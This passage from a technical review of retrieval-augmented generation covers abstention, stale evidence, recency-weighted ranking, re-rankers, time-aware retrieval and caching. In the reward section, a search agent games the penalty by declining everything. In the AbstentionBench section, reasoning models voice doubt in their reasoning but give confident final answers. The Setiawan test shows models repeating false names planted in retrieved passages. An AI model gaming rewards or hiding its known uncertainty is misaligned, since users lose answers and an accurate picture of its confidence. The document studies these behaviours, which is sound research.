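Commercial RAG products differ just as much. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, written by employees of CustomGPT.ai, compares that company's product with OpenAI's and Google's. They collected one document for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, loaded all the documents into each product and asked every question three times. CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 11.1% of the time, OpenAI's 3.3% and Google's 0.2%. When they answered, all three products were right 97% to 98% of the time.

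The documents contained the answer to 982 of the questions. CustomGPT.ai's product declined these questions 289 times in total, and 258 of those refusals had no citation, which suggests that the search had found nothing. The product gave fewer correct answers as a result, but declining was a reasonable response to an empty search. Better retrieval would prevent these refusals, whereas a model that declined less often would only be guessing in these cases.

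Search misses pages about obscure subjects more often, so a system that declines when its search finds nothing will decline more questions about Kelderby Town than about Real Madrid, even when a page with the answer exists.

### Training a model to decline

Instructions and thresholds leave the model itself unchanged. Joren and colleagues also tried training a small model, Mistral 7B, to say "I don't know". They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with retrieved documents. In 400 cases where the documents were insufficient, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". These are the results on Musique, a set of questions that each combine several facts:

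| | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuned with 400 "I don't know" examples | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

After training, the model declined less often than it had at the start, which was the opposite of the intended effect. The 400 examples made it decline slightly more than training on answers alone, but the other 1,600 seem to have taught it to answer almost everything. The researchers also kept whichever version of the model gave the most right answers, which favours guessing. The experiment used only one small model and the training was unstable, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't work.

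Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide broader evidence in *AbstentionBench* about how ordinary training affects refusals. Their test combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. They applied it to Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences between replies made the models decline more in most of the situations tested. The final stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, made them decline less.

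The two models in the test that were trained to reason at length declined 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their intermediate text often expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't say so in their answers.

These findings fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring, because rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones sets *L* at 0. But reasoning doesn't always make a model less willing to decline, since it made GPT-5.2 decline more often in *HalluHard*.

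A developer could put the penalty into the reward. A search agent would get 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*L* for a wrong answer, so it would learn to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*). But a model may learn to decline before it learns to search. If *L* is 1 and an untrained agent gets 30% of questions right, it scores an average of −0.4 points per question by answering everything. It can raise that to 0 immediately by declining everything, but then it never learns to write the queries that would have found the answers. Starting with a low penalty and raising it as the agent's searches improve might avoid this.

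Neither the Mistral fine-tuning nor the Tülu training used such a reward in a model that searches, and *Over-Searching* tests only changes to prompts and documents. It is therefore uncertain how much the reward would help with obscure or changing facts.

### When the evidence is outdated

*AbstentionBench* has a "stale" category for questions whose answers may have changed since training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the FreshQA answers from 28 October and 18 December 2024, and counted a question as one that a model without search should decline if its answer had changed. On FreshQA, more accurate models tended to be worse at declining these questions.

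This result counts less against the models than it seems to, because a model can recognise the kind of answer that changes but could not have predicted which answers would change in those seven weeks. The labels also fit some models poorly. If a club had changed its coach in March 2024, the test would still label the question as one Llama 3.1 should answer, even though that model's training data ends in December 2023.

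A fairer standard takes into account how long a fact is expected to last. If coaches stay 18 months on average, as assumed earlier, there is a 68% chance that Kelderby's coach at the cutoff is still in the job seven months later. A model that was certain at its cutoff that Martin Oakes was the coach should therefore answer "Martin Oakes" if *L* is 1 and decline if *L* is 4.

Instead of declining or answering without a caveat, a system can often do better by giving a dated answer, such as "Martin Oakes was the coach in April 2026, but this may have changed." The reader then has a true statement and knows what to check. Kirichenko and colleagues count replies with caveats as abstentions, so a dated answer would probably get full credit in the stale category.

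Search can make this caution disappear. Setiawan tested the same three small models with misleading passages. In one case, a passage about the singer of a song names Tami Lynn, and Setiawan replaced that name with Anne Archer throughout. The altered passage appeared among four others that didn't contain the answer, and the models were supposed to decline. The table shows how often they answered anyway. The last column shows the cost of each method, as the share of questions a model could answer correctly from good passages but now declined:

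| Method | Answered from misleading passages | Good answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of declining | 58.2% | 0.2% |
| Told to decline if the passages are insufficient | 41.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| Told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 5.3% |
| Declines if the answer differs from a confident answer from memory | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Declines if a passage contradicts a confident answer from memory | 14.0% | 31.0% |

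The instruction worked almost perfectly when the answer was missing, but it failed about 42% of the time when a false answer was present. In 63% of those failures, the model gave the planted name. The instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information, and passages with a false answer meet that condition.

Setiawan's scoring is strict because it counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. Without any passages, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no reason to doubt the planted name. A person who didn't know the song would also have believed it. Larger models might do better, since they remember more, but the experiment didn't include them.

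An outdated page creates the same problem. A staff page from September 2026 that names Martin Oakes is clear, relevant and, by Joren and colleagues' definition, sufficient. A model that checks only for sufficiency would therefore not decline to answer.

Checking search results against the model's memory would often do harm when a fact has changed. If the name in memory is Oakes, the system gives the wrong answer when the search returns the old staff page, and declines to give the right one when the search returns the announcement of Anna Lindqvist's appointment. Setiawan saw the first failure with Llama, when its memory and the altered passage supported the same wrong answer.

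A system has a better chance of declining when it should if it sees both the old page and the new one. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older GPT models on ten questions, each with two contradictory sources. One method generated several answers and declined if they were inconsistent or had little overlap with the sources. GPT-4o still answered seven of the ten under this method, because it picked one source and repeated that source's answer consistently. With just an instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o declined all ten, but it also declined one of ten answerable questions.

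Ten questions are far too few to estimate a reliable rate. If the two pages are dated September and November, declining is the wrong response because the dates show which coach is current. So declining prevents few errors from outdated evidence unless there is first some sign that the page is old.

### When the subject is partly familiar

When a subject is partly familiar, the model may supply from memory an answer that the documents lack, and that answer is sometimes right. In a small example from *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, the collected document did not contain the answer for 18 of the 1,000 questions. Each product was tested on these questions three times, making 54 attempts per product. Google's product answered 53 times and was right 33 times, even though it was instructed to decline if the documents didn't cover the question. OpenAI's product answered 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times,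 and each was right 6 times.

Google's product was therefore right in 62% of these answers. That is good enough if *L* is 1, but not if *L* is 4, the value the paper uses for its main score. The paper also counts right answers to these 18 questions as wrong, because the documents don't support them.

This choice affects the ranking. With *L* at 9, the paper gives Google's product 0.588 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.645. If only false answers counted against them, the published rates would give about 0.70 for Google and 0.66 for CustomGPT.ai, reversing their order. OpenAI's product comes first either way. The paper argues that a model couldn't correctly answer questions about a company's private documents from memory. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it, and the scoring rule favours CustomGPT.ai, the authors' employer, over Google.

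A system would do best if it could identify which of those 53 answers were guesses. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose having the model answer a question from several angles. For example, when the question is who rings the bells of Notre-Dame, a literary angle suggests Quasimodo, while a historical one may suggest real people. The method withholds an answer if the responses conflict or if most of them amount to "I don't know". A model guessing the architect of Kelderby's stand might well name a different person each time. But Hintsanen's results show that a model can be consistently wrong, so agreement between answers is only weak evidence that they are true.

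Declining to answer could prevent many errors here. In the invented example of a faintly familiar name, a model answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 60 of them wrong. Declining all 80 would be worthwhile if each wrong answer lost more than a third of the point earned by a right one. For a well-known name, the same policy would give up 94 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones. A single level of caution can't suit both cases, and if recognising a name suppresses a model's refusal, the model will be least cautious in some of the cases where it most needs caution. Checking for the particular fact, such as whether the architect's name appears in any retrieved page, avoids this problem because the check doesn't depend on how familiar the club is.

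## Dates and freshness in ranking, caching and the decision to search

An outdated page is unlikely to make a model decline to answer, so the system has to account for the page's age before the model answers. It can use dates to decide whether to search, how to rank pages, whether to reuse stored results and how to arrange the evidence in the prompt. These measures address facts that change, but how well they work also depends on how obscure the facts are.

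### Deciding whether to search

Mallen and colleagues' rule triggers a search when few people view the subject's Wikipedia page. A rule based on change would trigger one when the answer may no longer hold. The two rules disagree on half of the football questions:

| Question | Popularity rule | Change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the men's World Cup in 1966? | No search | No search |
| Who coaches Real Madrid? | No search | Search |
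| Who designed Kelderby Town's main stand? | Search | No search |
| Who coaches Kelderby Town? | Search | Search |

A system that searches whenever either rule calls for it would skip only the World Cup question.

The change rule needs an estimate of how long an answer will last. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorts questions into only two groups, "evergreen" and the rest. Its annotators usually treated a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, but they also considered the field. For example, astronomers recently revised the record for the largest known star, whereas nobody expects to find a new largest lake.

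Piryani and colleagues tested whether models can assign their twelve finer classes, which run from "within an hour" to "never". To label 4,031 questions, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to classify each one 13 times and kept the most frequent answer. In a sample of 240 questions, people agreed with 76% of the labels. The researchers then gave six other models only the text of each question. Gemma 3 27B did best, matching the label 52% of the time after seeing a few examples and 40% without them. With examples, it was within one class of the label 79% of the time.

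Misjudging how often an answer changes by just one class can change the decision to search. Suppose a model's training data ended seven months ago and answers change at a constant rate. The chance that a remembered answer is out of date is about 44% if answers last a year on average, but 18% if they last three years. A system that searches when the chance exceeds 30% would search in the first case and not in the second.

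The right class can also depend on circumstances, as with the leader of the Olympic medal table. For each such question, Piryani and colleagues described two situations that called for different classes. When given examples, Gemma chose correctly 47% of the time in the first situation and 45% in the second, but got both right only 14.8% of the time. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21%. The model therefore seems to favour one class regardless of the situation.

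The experiments test only the labels, not whether using them improves a system's answers. Even so, this signal should still work fairly well for obscure subjects, because the words "who coaches" suggest a changing answer whether the club is Real Madrid or Kelderby Town. However, the system is less likely to have information about a recent run of six losses if the club is Kelderby.

### A bonus for recent pages

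After a search, the simplest way to favour newer pages is to add a recency bonus to the similarity score:

score = *a* × similarity + (1 − *a*) × 0.5^(age/*h*)

Here *a* sets the weight of similarity, and *h* is the half-life, the age at which the bonus has fallen by half. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses default values of 0.7 for *a* and 14 days for *h*. Suppose one page has a similarity of 0.82 and is 180 days old, while another has a similarity of 0.74 and is 3 days old:

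- older page: 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.57
- newer page: 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.86 = 0.78

If the older page is a June profile of Martin Oakes and the newer one is a report on Anna Lindqvist's latest match, the formula ranks them correctly.

But the newer page could be old material with a recent edit. Suppose it is a club profile that still lists Oakes, and someone corrected a photo caption three days ago. The announcement of Lindqvist's appointment is 30 days old and has a similarity of 0.80, so it scores 0.63 and ranks below the profile, which scores 0.78. Even a similarity of 1 would raise the announcement's score only to 0.77. The profile's date correctly records its last edit, but the formula uses that date as evidence about the coach.

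Such edits are common. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor, and note that some site owners make cosmetic changes to rank higher in search results.

A half-life suited to the question can help. If coaches stay 18 months on average, as before, half have left after about 380 days. With that half-life, the announcement scores 0.84 and the edited profile 0.82, so the right page ranks first. But the longer half-life also makes the formula worse at separating pages dated just before the change from pages dated just after it. The difference in bonus between a 30-day-old page and a 60-day-old page shrinks from 0.053 to 0.015.

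Any recency bonus can worsen the ranking for stable facts. With the default settings, a 1998 article that names the stand's architect and has a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.63. A three-day-old match report that only mentions the stand has a similarity of 0.55 but scores 0.64, so it ranks higher. The system therefore needs to determine whether the answer changes over time before it applies the bonus.

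### Tests of the bonus

Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, using five queries such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities". The aim was to get the newest relevant description into the top ten. Similarity alone failed on all five queries. The formula succeeded on two with the default settings and on three with *a* lowered to 0.3. The share of the top ten that was on topic fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default settings and 68% with the lower *a*.

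Five queries are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the failures show a limit of the method. For four of the queries, the newest relevant description wasn't among the 50 most similar. For the query about privilege escalation, it ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and the formula raised it only to 314th, or 104th with the lower *a*. Many systems select a short list by similarity and then rank it again. If they use dates only in the second step, the newest page may already have been left off the list.

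The settings also don't carry over between collections. In a collection of about 850,000 computer logon records, the default settings never brought up the newest relevant record, but a half-life of three days with *a* at 0.3 did for both queries tested.

*When Old Facts Return* (2026) tests the cruder method of sorting retrieved statements by when the system stored them. This can push relevant statements down the list. It could also make an old fact look new, since a system that reads last season's match report today would store it with today's date. The paper adds that a model told to favour recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

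### Re-rankers that see the dates

Fang and colleagues' test with invented dates suggests that language models favour recent pages too readily when they re-rank search results, although they could in principle judge when a date matters. Larger models were generally less affected. The dates reversed 25% of Llama 3 8B's choices between equally relevant passages and 9% of Qwen2.5 72B's.

In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used templates to write 3,658 questions about current facts, each in two wordings, and gave re-rankers 51 dated Wikipedia passages per question. One passage contained the current answer, and the others were outdated or current but uninformative. They scored each re-ranker by mean average precision. With one right passage per question, this is 100 times the average of 1 divided by that passage's rank, so a re-ranker that always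 put it second would score 50.

The strongest re-ranker on average, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66 when the question asked for the latest fact and 59 when only the tense implied it. Across all 19 re-rankers, 84% to 98% of the passages wrongly placed above the right one were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers prefer older passages with richer content. The percentages alone don't establish this, because they also depend on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If 45 were, about 90% of the passages wrongly placed above the right one would be outdated even with a re-ranker that ignored dates.

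The two studies are compatible if dates have a modest effect, as they did when Hu and colleagues swapped them between pages. A recent date can decide between two equally relevant passages, but it may not be enough when the older passage matches the question much better.

An and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-Reranker-8B. In one method, software repeatedly revised the re-ranker's instruction after a language model had analysed its mistakes. The table shows mean average precision on changing facts, averaged over both wordings, and on stable facts:

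| Version | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Date score added to relevance score | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Instruction that favours changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction that favours stable facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

Adding a date score greatly improved the ranking for changing facts but ruined it for stable ones. The test on stable facts was harsh because the researchers attached random dates to those passages, so a date score could only add noise. But the last three versions were given the same random dates and lost little or nothing, so a re-ranker can evidently learn when to ignore a date, which a fixed bonus can't do. Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as the more elaborate search for instructions.

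### Retrievers that compare periods

A recency bonus doesn't help with a question about the past, such as who coached Kelderby Town in June 2025. Time-aware retrievers instead match the time in the question to the time in the document. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes one called TempRetriever, which builds the dates of the query and the document into their vectors.

Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, add a separate time score to an existing vector retriever. They represent a period of *n* days as a bell curve centred on its midpoint μ, with variance σ² = *n*²/12. If period 1 comes from the question and period 2 from the passage, then

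mismatch = ½ ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

compatibility = 1/(1 + mismatch)

For a question about June 2025, a passage about all of 2025 has a compatibility of 0.33, and one about all of 2023 has 0.04. The measure is asymmetric. A passage about June 2025 gets only 0.01 for a question about all of 2025, because the passage covers a small part of the year.

These values are the training targets for a small neural network, which learns to put pairs of texts in the same order. The system then combines the network's score with ordinary similarity.

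On TimeQA, whose questions contain phrases such as "in 2007", adding the time score to the E5 retriever raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29% to 38%. Results on another test set, TempReason, were mixed. The right passages reached the top five less often with all four retrievers tested, and a program that extracted dates with hand-written rules did better than the neural network. The best weight for time ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across three test sets.

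The benefit for "Who coaches Kelderby Town?" is less clear, because the question states no period. If the system added today's date, the formula would give a compatibility close to zero to a passage that mentions only the day of Lindqvist's appointment, even though Lindqvist is still in the job. The trained network may give such a passage a higher score than the formula does.

### Reusing stored results

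A cache stores earlier search results so that the system can reuse them for similar questions. This saves time and money, but the stored answer may be out of date. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes FreshCache, a cache that estimates this risk from the type of question. It stores answers, lists of web addresses and page texts separately, and sets the strictest limit for answers.

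To see how quickly pages change, they collected web pages for 8,072 questions and fetched them again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. A page counted as changed if its main text was no longer identical. They then fitted a half-life to each type of question. The estimated risk that an answer stored *t* hours ago is out of date is

risk = 1 − 0.5^(1.5*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the half-life in hours. Mansoor and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 by hand to make the cache more cautious with answers than with pages. The cache may reuse an answer only if the risk is at most 10%, which gives these limits:

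| Type of question | Half-life | Longest reuse of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless (history, definitions) | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Slow (company and policy facts) | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Medium (finance and news) | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Fast (live scores and prices) | 3 hours | 18 minutes |

They assumed a half-life of 30 seconds for a fifth type, real-time questions, and the cache never reuses those results.

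These half-lives measure how quickly the text of a page changes. A page about a battle may change within three weeks because an editor rewords a sentence or a view counter goes up, while the date of the battle stays the same. Mansoor and colleagues asked a small language model to judge 396 cases in which a page had changed after 24 hours. It judged that only 34.3% of the changes would have made a stored answer wrong. The share was 33.3% for fast questions and 4.5% for timeless ones.

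If these shares hold over time, dividing the half-lives by them gives a rough half-life for the answers, about 9 hours for fast questions and 16 months for timeless ones. The second figure is still far too short for a historical fact, but it is based on a single change out of 22, which the small model may have misclassified.

In a simulation with 31,201 questions, FreshCache avoided 98% of searches after 24 hours, and 3.3% of its reused results came from pages that had changed. A cache with fixed expiry times avoided 72% of searches, with an error rate of 14.9%. A version of FreshCache with a trained risk model lowered the error rate to 0.1%.

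The error rate doesn't measure whether the stored answer belonged to the right question. FreshCache matches questions by the similarity of their vectors, then checks that they contain the same names. In a test of 20 pairs of different questions, five pairs were still accepted as matches. In one of them, the first question asked whom King Oedipus married and the second asked which Beatle produced *Life of Brian*. FreshCache may therefore have avoided some searches by returning wrong answers that the simulation didn't count.

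FreshCache also did much worse on DailyQA, a set of questions about sport, finance and current events. The half-life rule reused results for only 25.1% of questions, with an error rate of 16.3%, and the trained version reused almost nothing.

A question about Kelderby's coach would probably count as slow, so the cache could keep returning Oakes for up to 39 hours after storing the answer. But few people ask about Kelderby Town, so the cache would seldom reuse that answer. A more likely problem is that the cache treats a question about a similarly named club as the same question.

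### Putting dated evidence in order

Finally, a system can use dates in the prompt. In 2023, *FreshLLMs* introduced FreshPrompt alongside FreshQA. FreshPrompt sends the question unchanged to Google and writes each result in the same format, with its source, date, title, snippet and highlighted words. It sorts the results from oldest to newest, so the newest comes just before the question. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to reason from the evidence to an up-to-date answer.

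FreshPrompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA from 28.6% to 75.6% in April 2023. The order of the search results contributed little. In a version that supplied only snippets, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the results in date order, 74.0% in Google's order and 72.4% in random order. The first two scores differ by only four or five questions. Adding the source, date and other details to the snippets raised accuracy by less than one point.

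The number of results mattered far more. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result, 70.6% with five, 75.6% with ten and 77.6% with fifteen.

Later tests don't support putting the newest page last as a general rule. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, that order helped Qwen2.5 7B but hurt Llama 3.1 70B. When An and colleagues adapted FreshPrompt for re-ranking, the score on changing facts fell from 62.4 to 57.6, but their re-ranker judges one passage at a time, so this result concerns the worked examples and not the order. Developers would have to test the order on their own model. They might gain more from putting a date in the question, which Hossain and colleagues found often produced a newer answer.

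### Why these signals are weaker for obscure subjects

Most of these methods choose between pages, but an obscure subject may have only one. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with a single result, which suggests that a system is less accurate when it has nothing to compare. If the only page about Kelderby's coach is an old staff list, it will rank first however much weight the system gives to dates.

Small sites may also publish pages without dates, so the ranking formula has to assume an age. If it treats an undated page as very old, the club's own announcement, with a similarity of 0.82, scores 0.57, and any three-day-old page with a similarity above 0.45 would beat it. If it treats undated pages as new, it gives the full bonus to undated staff lists from past seasons. Hassani and colleagues' retriever has a similar gap, because every passage in its training contained a time expression.

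The system can't rely on web servers to supply the missing information. Mansoor and colleagues asked 53 servers to send a page only if it had changed since the last visit. Only 11.3% of the servers responded that the page was unchanged, and most of the rest sent the whole page anyway.

The hardest case is when nobody has written a later page. *When Old Facts Return* also tests a memory that retires a stored statement once a newer one replaces it, but that method needs the newer statement. If no site reports Lindqvist's appointment, October's match report remains the newest page about the coach, and every rule that favours recent pages will favour "Martin Oakes". A stated end date would help, as it did for the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, but staff lists rarely have one.

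The tests largely avoid these conditions. An and colleagues included a subject only if Wikidata listed at least two dated values since 2020 and Wikipedia confirmed both the latest value and an earlier one, so every passage had a date and one of them always contained the current answer. Better re-ranking would probably help less for a club whose Wikipedia page nobody maintains.

A system could still compare a page's age with how long the answer usually lasts, which requires no second page. If coaches stay 18 months on average, a three-month-old staff list has about a 15% chance of being out of date, and a three-year-old one about 86%. The system could answer from the newer list and give its date. If it had only the older list, it could search again or say that the information is probably old. This method would need both the page's date and an estimate of how long the answer lasts, such as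 the classes Piryani and colleagues assign, so it would fail if either were wrong. None of these studies has tested it on obscure subjects.
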